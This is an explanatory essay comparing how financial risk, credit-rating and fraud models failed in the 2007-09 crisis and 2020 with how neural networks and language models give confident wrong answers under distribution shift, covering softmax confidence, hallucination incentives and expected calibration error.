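# What financial model failures in crises suggest about AI systems facing unprecedented conditions

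## What is being compared: financial models and general-purpose AI

Banks, card companies and investment firms use statistical models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or how much a portfolio could lose by tomorrow. Analysts build such a model from past cases with known outcomes, choosing the formula that would have predicted those outcomes most closely, and then apply it to new cases. This works well while the new cases resemble the old ones, but several times since 2007 they have abruptly stopped doing so. The failures that followed are well recorded because it is clear whether a loan has defaulted, and trading losses have specific dates and amounts.

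General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is also fitted to past data, though its data and tasks are far broader. Whether the failures of financial models help predict how it will behave in unprecedented conditions depends on what each kind of model does.

### What financial models take in and put out

Credit scores are the most familiar case. As the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the process, a model builder takes a sample of people's credit records at two dates, typically 18 to 24 months apart. The earlier records supply the inputs, such as missed payments and the share of a card limit in use. The later ones show who fell seriously behind. A logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the weights b that best link the inputs x to the odds of repayment:

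log(probability of repaying ÷ probability of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The builder turns the weights into points, and a person's score is the sum of their points. In the most common version, the score is rescaled to run from 300 to 850. A typical model has only eight to fifteen inputs. FICO, whose score most US lenders use, weights payment history at 35%, amounts owed at 30%, length of credit history at 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types at 10% each. None of these five categories covers the borrower's job or the state of the economy. Builders re-estimate the weights every couple of years, and more often in volatile periods. In August 2007, just as the financial crisis was starting, the Federal Reserve reported that the models had proved robust in differing economic conditions.

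Fraud detectors run on a much shorter cycle. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one that a payments company uses every day. It takes the details of a purchase (amount, merchant, time) and a summary of the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of recent purchases, and outputs a probability of fraud. Investigators phone the cardholders behind a small number of the most suspicious transactions, and their findings go into the next retraining, usually that same night. Any other transaction counts as genuine if no customer disputes it within a set period, such as a month. So the newest information covers only payments that already looked suspicious, and a new type of fraud that scores low can go unconfirmed for weeks.

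Demand forecasts and economic forecasts predict a quantity. A retailer's demand model uses past sales, prices, promotions and the time of year to predict how many units will sell next week. An economic forecasting model uses past values of series such as output, employment and interest rates to predict future ones, and often gives a range around its central figure. Analysts fit both kinds of model by choosing the coefficients that would have best predicted each past value from the values before it. The forecasts therefore depend on past patterns continuing, such as sales rising in December or spending following income.

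Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a position should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more. European banks usually compute it by historical simulation, the method used by 72% of the 54 banks in a 2020 supervisory exercise, according to Risk.net's *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*. The bank works out what its present portfolio would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, and takes roughly the fifth-largest loss as its 99% VaR. If markets were calm over that period, the VaR will be small.

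Bank supervisors knew that value-at-risk (VaR) models had limits when they wrote them into the rules. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. The models had to use a 99% confidence level, a price shock equivalent to ten trading days and at least one year of historical data. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR over the last sixty business days. The multiplier of three was partly meant to allow for faults the committee listed: extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and "the past is not always a good approximation of the future". The committee also recognised that no length of historical data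 is ideal, because a short period may cover only quiet markets and a long one makes the model slow to respond when conditions change. VoxEU's *When risk models hallucinate*, a column on systemic risk, uses the AI term "hallucinate" for what happens when someone forces a model to assign probabilities to extreme events that were absent from its training data.

### Three ways for the data to change

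A distribution shift is a change between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. A single case unlike those the model was built on is out of distribution. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found researchers using half a dozen names for the general idea and proposed a formal definition. Under this definition, a shift has occurred when the joint probability P(y, x) of the outcome y and the inputs x differs between training and use. Since P(y, x) equals both P(y | x) × P(x) and P(x | y) × P(y), some of these factors can change while others stay the same.

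A hypothetical lender predicts defaults from one input, whether an applicant uses little or much of their card limit. Its last 1,000 borrowers included 800 light users, of whom 5% defaulted, and 200 heavy users, of whom 30% defaulted, for a total of 100 defaults. The lender's model consists of those two percentages.

| | Light / heavy users | True default rates | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
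|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 800 / 200 | 5% / 30% | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs change | 500 / 500 | 5% / 30% | 175 | 175 |
| Outcome rates change | 756 / 244 | 11% / 49% | 111 | 200 |
| Link changes | 800 / 200 | 30% / 30% | 100 | 300 |

In covariate shift, only the inputs change, so P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Here, the lender attracts more heavy users, but each type of borrower behaves as before. Losses rise, and a model that is accurate for every type of borrower predicts the rise correctly. Real models may predict it less well, because a formula fitted mostly to light users may fit heavy users poorly.

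When outcome rates change (prior probability shift), the total number of defaulters doubles to 200, but 60% of them are still heavy users, and the share of heavy users among people who repay is also unchanged. In formal terms, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve this type for problems where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. The loan example fits if financial trouble causes heavy card use. The model now understates every borrower's risk but still ranks them correctly, and anyone who knows the new overall default rate can correct the estimates by multiplying everyone's odds of default by 2.25.

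Concept drift occurs when the same inputs start leading to different outcomes. Suppose the town's main employer, whose staff were mostly careful borrowers, closes. Light users now default as often as heavy ones, so card use no longer helps the lender predict default. The applications look the same as last year's, so a lender who monitors only the inputs will notice nothing until the payments stop. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the three to handle. A severe crisis can easily change both the inputs and their link to outcomes, but they set that case aside because in 2012 they considered it rarer and impossible to solve.

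A shift can also exist from the start, when a model's training data don't represent the cases it will be used on. A lender learns whether its customers repaid, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. Credit modellers have written extensively about how to fill that gap.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives a hundred borrowers a 40% chance of serious delinquency, about forty should become seriously delinquent. Lenders can use experience to attach a probability to each band of credit scores, which are not themselves probabilities. In the figures the Federal Reserve reported, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, and fewer than 1% among those scoring 760 or more. Backtesting checks the calibration of VaR by comparing each day's figure with the gain or loss that followed.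 At the 99% level, losses should exceed the figure on two or three days in a trading year of 250.

A model can lose its calibration and still rank cases correctly. After default rates double, the lender above still ranks its borrowers correctly, but those it gives a 5% chance of default now default 11% of the time. Many common tests of credit models would miss this error because they measure only how well the scores separate good accounts from bad. An average failure rate can also hide a problem. A 99% VaR model that fails on 25 days out of 2,500 has exactly the expected failure rate of 1%, even if all 25 days fell in the same two months.

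### General-purpose AI and AI agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of a text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that error smaller. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by fitting it to examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that people prefer, and rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems. Credit modellers use the same basic method of adjusting numbers until the output fits the examples.

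A general-purpose model's output is much harder to define than that of a credit model, which predicts one outcome from a dozen inputs. The credit model's owner can draw up a table like the one above and see which part has changed. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and its training data come from across the internet. The definition of distribution shift still applies, but outsiders seldom know what the training data contained, so they often cannot tell whether a given request is out of distribution.

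An AI agent also acts on its own outputs, whereas a scorecard only produces a number, which the lender's rules or staff use to decide what to do. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language, along with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to operate. It makes a plan, takes a step and uses the result to choose the next one, with much less human oversight. Later steps can therefore build on an earlier mistake, although the agent, unlike a scorecard, can look up information as it works.

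### Five episodes

The evidence from finance comes mostly from these events:

- **August 2007:** Hedge funds that traded shares by similar statistical rules took sudden heavy losses within a few days, while the market as a whole moved little.
- **2007–09:** Securities built from pools of loans, among them collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), lost far more than their credit ratings implied, and banks made large trading losses from risks that, according to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, the 1996 rules had failed to capture.
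- **May 2010:** On the afternoon of 6 May, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the fall, in what became known as the flash crash.
- **March 2020:** Pandemic lockdowns and emergency government support changed how people earned, spent and repaid, and models for credit, fraud and forecasting went wrong together.
- **Zillow in 2021:** The US property company Zillow announced in November that it would close its business of buying and reselling homes, after failing to forecast house prices accurately enough.

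*When models fail*, a book chapter on Risk.net, describes the failures of 2007–08 as closer to "we should have seen it coming" and those of 2020 as closer to "we could not have seen this coming". The contrast is slightly oversimplified but useful. Modellers could have given more weight to a possible fall in US house prices, whereas data from 2019 contained no example of governments ordering much of a modern economy to close. Better testing in advance helps mainly with possibilities that somebody has thought of.

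### What an argument from analogy needs

Credit models and language models have many similarities, but much of what they share is irrelevant to this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein to show why an analogy can't be judged by counting similarities. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

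An argument by analogy depends on a connection between features of the better-known case. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that connection to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if an essential feature of the better-known case proved to be missing from the other. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with flowing fluid, but heat turned out not to be conserved as a fluid is, so Hesse rejected the analogy. Paul Bartha later proposed a more permissive account. He accepts noncausal connections and counts a difference as critical only if it bears on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

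A comparison between finance and AI should therefore start with a shared mechanism that is specific enough to trace. For example, a financial model built on calm years gives low risk estimates because its data contain no crash, and one can ask whether anything corresponding happens in a language model. Saying that both are complex is too vague. There should also be evidence that the mechanism operates in both cases. Bartha asks only for reason to think that the connection could hold in the second case, which is sensible where nobody can check. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically turn to analogies, which are much weaker than statistical arguments, in fields they do not yet understand well. But researchers can test AI models directly, much as Benjamin Franklin proposed to test his analogy in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared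 with electricity in the laboratory, guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to find out.

Finally, the comparison requires that no difference between financial models and AI agents cancels the mechanism. An agent's ability to look things up could be such a difference. A credit-scoring model has no input for the news, but an agent with a web browser can read about a lockdown on the day a government declares it. If agents reliably used such information to correct their answers, we could infer little about them from the financial record of concept drift.

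## How credit models gave confident wrong answers before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, banks turned large numbers of risky US mortgages into securities that the main credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, judged almost certain to pay. By mid-2007, some 37,000 such "structured" issues in the United States had the top rating, AAA. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bonds. Many of the most complex structured products collapsed soon afterwards. Outsiders can follow the calculations behind the ratings step by step.

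### From mortgage data to a AAA rating

A bank gathers a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on the payments. It divides the claims into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, the mezzanine tranche the next, and the senior tranche loses money only once the others are worthless. Suppose a pool holds two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim on the pool fails only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance and is no safer than either bond. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applies the same idea to a pool of perhaps a hundred loans or bonds.

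To rate a tranche, an agency uses data on past borrowers to estimate the probability that each loan will default. There was little useful data on subprime mortgages, those made to people with weak credit records, because almost none existed before 1998 and US house prices rose almost continuously afterwards. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues) notes that the industry's databases followed loans rather than people, so when a struggling borrower refinanced, the original loan counted as a success even if the new one later went bad.

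The agency also needs to know how likely borrowers are to default together. The usual tool was the Gaussian copula, a formula that combines borrowers' separate default probabilities into one joint distribution. According to MacKenzie and Spears's *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (2014), the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek developed the earliest version in finance between 1987 and 1991. Around 2000 David X. Li, a trained actuary, extended it to cover when borrowers default as well as whether they do. He borrowed the method from research on annuities for married couples, where one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying.

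In the one-factor version, each loan i receives a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

- **M** is a factor common to all the loans, usually read as the state of the economy.
- **Zᵢ** is the luck of borrower i alone, such as a divorce or an illness.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the scores of any two loans. At 0 only individual luck matters, and at 1 only the economy does.

M and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the square roots keep the standard deviation of the score at 1 too. A loan defaults if its score falls below N⁻¹(p), the point that a normal variable falls below with probability p, where p is the loan's default probability. For p = 5% the threshold is −1.645. Once M is known, the loans are independent of one another, and each defaults with probability

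p(M) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) ÷ √(1 − ρ) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, about 2.5% of loans default in an average economy (M = 0) and about 26% in a very bad one (M = −2).

A computer draws M and all the Zᵢ many thousands of times and records the pool's loss each time, which gives the loss distribution. S&P's program, CDO Evaluator, could run 100,000 such scenarios on a personal computer in about two and a half minutes. The share of scenarios in which a tranche loses money is its estimated default probability. The agency compared this with a table to find the rating, which a committee could still adjust. Fitch's table allowed a 0.19% chance of default over ten years for a AAA security and 7.26% for a BBB− security, the lowest "investment grade".

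Many mortgages went through this process twice. Banks first sliced pools of mortgages into mortgage-backed securities, then gathered mezzanine tranches of those securities into CDOs and sliced them again. At the rating agencies, one group rated the securities and another rated the CDOs. The CDO group had hardly any data on how often mortgage-backed securities default together. In 2001 S&P set the correlation between securities from the same sector at 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry.

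The formula suggests why that was too low. In a large pool of mortgages, individual bad luck mostly averages out, so whether a mezzanine tranche fails depends almost entirely on M. If two tranches come from similar pools and face the same housing market, they will tend to fail together, so the correlation between them should be much closer to 1.

### A pool of 100 loans

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and the senior tranche loses money if 13 or more default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to that tranche is about 0.15%.

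Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a downturn in which 23% of loans default, and that 3% default otherwise. The average default rate is still 5%, since 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. But in a downturn 13 or more defaults are almost certain, so the senior tranche has about a 10% chance of losing money, nearly 70 times the earlier figure.

Coval and colleagues simulated a pool that falls between these cases. It has 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and a default correlation of 0.20. Investors recover half the value of any bond that defaults. Their mezzanine tranche starts to lose money at the 13th default, so the three results are directly comparable. The ratings below come from applying Fitch's default rates to each result.

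| Assumption about how defaults are linked | Chance of 13 or more defaults | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15% | AA+ |
| Correlation of 0.20 (Coval and colleagues) | 2.07% | BBB− |
| 10% chance of a downturn | 10% | B+ |

The same claim on loans of the same average quality can be rated one step below the top or deep in "junk" territory, depending on how closely the model assumes the loans' defaults are linked.

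An analyst whose data came only from good years would do worse. They would see a default rate of 3% and no sign that the loans were linked, so they would put the chance of 13 or more defaults at about one in 100,000. More loans from the same good years would make the 3% estimate more precise without revealing the downturn.

### How the uncertainty disappeared

The agency's calculation produces one default probability and one rating. An investor can't tell from a AAA rating whether the inputs came from a century of records or a guess.

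Ignoring that uncertainty biases the result. Suppose the analyst of the 100 loans knows only that the true default rate is equally likely to be 2.5% or 7.5%. The best single estimate is still 5%, and defaults are independent once the true rate is known. But the chance of 13 or more defaults is now about 1.8%, about twelve times the 0.15% the analyst gets by assuming the rate is exactly 5%. Uncertainty about a number that all the loans share works like correlation, because if the estimate is too low for one loan, it is too low for all of them.

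Coval and colleagues measured how much such errors matter by building a "CDO-squared", a CDO made from the mezzanine tranches of 40 ordinary ones, and changing one input at a time.

| Inputs | Senior tranche, CDO | Mezzanine tranche, CDO | Mezzanine tranche, CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability 5%, correlation 0.20 | AAA | BBB− | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | B+ | BBB− |
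| Default probability 10% | A+ | CCC | Below the scale |
| Correlation 0.40 | A+ | BB− | B+ |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB− | B+ | C |

Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would lower the underlying bonds only from BB+ to BB−, but it would lower the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to the edge of junk. At 10%, that tranche would lose half of its expected payoff.

When the default probability doubles, the expected payoff of an ordinary CDO's senior tranche falls by only 0.01%. Its rating still drops, because Fitch's ten investment-grade categories all lie between annual default rates of 0.02% and 0.75%, so a tiny change in risk moves a security several steps. The serious damage occurs in the second round of slicing. The simulation understates this damage because it treats the 40 pools as unrelated, while real pools of subprime mortgages all depended on US house prices.

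Coval and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which averages over the plausible values of each input instead of choosing one. They add that banks could issue far fewer AAA securities under this method. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products.

### Predicted and actual defaults

Until 2004 the rating agencies' record on mortgage-backed securities looked excellent. S&P had downgraded 0.5% of the 6,137 it had rated AAA since 1978, and 0.07% had defaulted. Upgrades of BBB securities outnumbered downgrades by more than five to one. The record was accurate, but it covered a period without a national fall in house prices.

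In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs built from mortgage-backed and similar securities, and 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were downgraded to junk. Defaults followed the downgrades. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that S&P had put the chance of a AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times as many.

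Almost none of the ordinary mortgage-backed securities rated AAA had defaulted when Gerardi and colleagues wrote in late 2008, although many lower-rated ones were nearly worthless. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 had fallen from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5. A CDO built from securities like these could not protect even its senior tranche.

Fitch's staff knew what conditions would make their models fail, but the ratings carried no warning of this. On a conference call in March 2007, an investment firm asked what drove the ratings. Fitch named credit scores and steadily rising house prices, and said that if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, the models would "break down completely". It said losses might then reach the AA or AAA tranches.

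### Twenty-five standard deviations

Banks' trading models produced an even more extreme case of false confidence. In August 2007, as funds run by Goldman Sachs took heavy losses, its chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was "seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

A standard deviation measures the typical size of a daily gain or loss. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations or more has a probability of about 3 in 10¹³⁸ on any given day. The universe is roughly 5 × 10¹² days old, so a bank that had traded every day since the Big Bang would have had essentially no chance of seeing one such loss, let alone several in a week.

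The remark describes terrible luck only if the model is right. Suppose a manager had given the model a one-in-a-million chance of being badly wrong, and had thought that even then such a loss would occur only one day in 10,000. The chance of a wrong model and a huge loss together is 1 in 10¹⁰, which is still more than 10¹²⁰ times the chance of the loss under a correct model. After a single such day, the manager should be practically certain that the model is wrong. The most likely error is in the standard deviation, which came from calmer markets, or in the assumption of a normal distribution.

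Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) that statistics from stable periods offer little guidance in a crisis, and that the forecasts of standard risk models were not robust. To estimate the probability of losses larger than any in its data, a model has to extend a curve fitted to ordinary days, but data from those days give little basis for choosing the curve. Student's t distribution, a common alternative to the normal distribution, has fatter tails. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it gives a loss of two standard deviations or more a probability of 2.0% a day, against 2.3% for the normal distribution. An analyst with a year of data could hardly tell those two probabilities apart. Yet the t distribution implies a loss of 25 standard deviations or more about once in 300 years of trading, while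 the normal distribution implies that such a loss will practically never happen.

Credit ratings required extrapolating from limited data. A AAA rating from Fitch corresponded to about one default in 500 over ten years. If defaults are unrelated, a decade of data on several thousand securities is enough to check that figure. But if they all happen in the same national slump, each decade counts as only one observation, and the agencies had about one decade of data on subprime loans.

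### The model or the odds?

On the usual account, the models failed because they had never seen house prices fall. Gerardi and colleagues tested this by going back to what analysts could have known in 2005. They split the growth of foreclosures over time into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The term df/dp is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, which the model estimates. The term dp/dt is how prices will move over time, for which analysts mostly relied on scenarios.

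Lenders that sold on their loans had less reason to screen borrowers, but measurable changes in the loans explain little of the rise in defaults before the crisis. Of the subprime loans made in 1999–2004, 4.60% defaulted within a year. A model fitted to those loans predicts a rate of 4.55% for loans made in 2005–06, but the actual rate was 9.28%. Nicholas Souleles, commenting on this analysis, objected that it tested only a few combinations of risky features and could understate their effect.

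The researchers then gave models the actual path of house prices. Using property records from Massachusetts, they fitted one model to homes bought in 2000–04, when prices in the state rose by more than 10% a year. This model accounted for about 85% of later foreclosures among subprime buyers from 2004, and 63% among those from 2005. It had almost no data on homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth, but it still estimated roughly the right relationship between foreclosure and home equity. A model fitted to homes bought in 1990–2004 did worse, accounting for about a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. Its data included a severe local slump in prices, but most of its buyers were not subprime borrowers.

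So extrapolation beyond the data did not fail completely. A model with a sensible form could have predicted large losses if someone had entered falling prices, though it would have underestimated their size.

Some analysts did enter falling prices. In August 2005 one large investment bank published five scenarios for a typical pool of subprime loans:

| Scenario | House-price growth | Probability |
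|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | Slows to 5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

In its meltdown scenario, the bank predicted losses of 17.1% of the original loans. House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on comparable pools. The bank had estimated the consequences almost exactly, but it gave the scenario a probability of one in twenty and did not discuss it further.

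Other banks reasoned similarly. One noted in December 2005 that national house prices had not fallen year over year since at least 1972, and called the risk of a national decline remote. Analysts at another bank had already pointed out that this was true only before adjusting for inflation, but few people expected prices to fall by 20%.

The banks' analysts, then, erred mostly in the probabilities they gave each scenario. The rating agencies also had a faulty model. In September 2005 S&P tested a 30% fall in house prices for half of a mortgage pool and a 10% fall for the other half, a scenario at least as bad as the meltdown. S&P predicted total losses of only 5.8% and no damage to any investment-grade tranche. Analysts at one bank ran the same scenario and got losses more than twice as high. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that S&P greatly underestimated how strongly losses respond to house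 prices. Deborah Lucas, who commented on the paper, thought it more likely that S&P understood how prices affect single mortgages but mishandled the correlation between mortgages.

Even the bank's optimistic weights could not justify the ratings on many CDOs. Coval and colleagues loosely compare BBB-rated subprime mortgage-backed securities to the mezzanine tranche in their simulation, which covers losses from 6% to 12% of the pool. The 17.1% loss in the bank's meltdown scenario would wipe out such a tranche. A CDO made only of such tranches, from pools like the one the bank analysed, would then lose everything, including its senior slice. The bank gave this scenario a 5% chance, about 26 times what Fitch allowed for AAA over ten years. That is far too high for a top rating, so the agencies' models were wrong even if nobody could have known that house prices were about to fall.

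Lucas also doubted that banks believed the probabilities they published. Banks use research reports to help sell securities, and publishing a high probability of a crash would have amounted to advice not to buy. She took the narrow interest-rate margins on risky debt as a sign that many investors knew about the danger and accepted it. If she is right, the 5% reflects what a bank was willing to publish, and better statistics alone would have changed little.

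### Modellers who distrusted the formula

Many of the people who worked with the Gaussian copula did not believe in it. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) draws on 114 interviews with people in the credit markets. Of the five modellers who gave an opinion of the formula in interviews before the crisis, four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One critic called it "fundamentally flawed" and said it was really an elaborate way of interpolating between prices. The fifth modeller defended it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events, and he was experimenting with the t distribution.

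Critics of the Gaussian copula formula complained mainly that it did not fit market prices. If the formula were right, a single correlation would explain the prices of all the tranches of a CDO, because they share the same pool of assets. To reproduce those prices, traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the mezzanine ones.

Quants kept using the Gaussian copula, the standard formula for valuing collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), because their banks were organised around it. Traders at different firms negotiated complicated deals by quoting the correlation that the formula implied. Bonuses were a stronger reason to keep it. A CDO trade could last ten years, and traders wanted to book the expected profit on the first day so that they would be paid for it before they left the bank. Accountants allowed this only if the valuation came from a standard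 model, and risk managers used the same model to check whether a trader had hedged a position. A trader with a better formula would have appeared to be taking reckless risks and might have lost money for years before being proved right. J.P. Morgan's modellers invented the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only about a year later, because everyone else had.

These traders mostly dealt in CDOs of corporate debt, where losses were large but survivable. The ruinous losses came from CDOs of mortgage-backed securities that the agencies had rated: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. MacKenzie and Spears therefore reject the popular claim that Li's formula "killed Wall Street". The agencies had only partly adopted his version by then, and the default probabilities and correlations they entered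 into their models did far more harm.

Banks could download the agencies' rating software and test a CDO before submitting it. Two interviewees described programs that searched for the highest-yielding pool of securities that would still produce a large AAA tranche. A high yield usually meant investors saw more risk in a security than its rating implied, so the search tended to pick the pools whose risk the rating model most underestimated.

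## How general-purpose AI gives confident wrong answers in new situations

A rating agency's model returned a default probability for every pool of loans, even when it had little data on loans of that kind. Neural networks also return an answer for every input, and their final calculation can assign high confidence to an answer about an unfamiliar case.

### Softmax confidence

Consider a network that sorts photos into cats, dogs and horses. For each photo it computes a score z for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

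pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here k is the number of options. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. If a photo of a cat gets scores of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 97.6%.

Suppose someone enters a photo of a toaster, and the scores are −4, −8 and −9. All three are ten points lower than before, which could have been a warning that no label fits. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which have not changed, so "cat" gets 97.6% again. The formula always divides 100% among the available labels, so its output cannot show that the input is unfamiliar. The builder could add a fourth label, "none of these", but the network would learn to use it only from the odd photos the builder thought to include.

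A model's confidence can rise as cases get further from its training data. With two options, softmax reduces to the logistic formula used in credit scoring, and the probability depends on the gap between the two options' scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. In a logistic regression, a case ten times as far from the dividing line has ten times the gap, so the model gives its highest confidence to extreme cases, even if its data contained none. The same happens in many simple neural networks, because their scores also follow straight lines far from the data. Large language models rescale their internal numbers at each layer, which limits this growth, but they still use softmax to pick words.

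A language model's options are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Unlike the photo sorter, a language model can produce the words "I don't know", but how likely it is to do so depends on its training.

### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The inconsistent answers show that the model lacked this information, but a user who asked once would have seen a single precise date.

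"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces these errors to pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but birthdays are arbitrary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. A model that imitates text well will follow "her birthday is" with a date, whether or not it has any information about the person.

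Kalai and colleagues also prove more generally that a pre-trained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid, even if the training data contain no errors. A model could avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know", but pre-training penalises this because it imitates the training text badly. News from after the training data end is an extreme case because it never appears in the data.

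Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this grading.

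"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. If the model's confidence is 80%, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

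The same incentives operate during training. Developers often reward a model for correct answers to maths problems and give it nothing otherwise, so a confident wrong answer scores no worse than a tentative one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves, and describes a remedy that adds a calibration score to the reward. Human feedback can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones, so a model can receive a higher reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

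Some researchers consider such errors unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is largely about whether "I don't know" counts as an error. It would often be the most useful answer available to a user facing an unprecedented event.

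### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far stated confidence departs from reality is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) defines it, researchers sort a model's answers into ten equal bands of stated confidence. In each band they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the answers:

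ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into three of the bands.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13, so on average the stated confidence is off by 13 percentage points.

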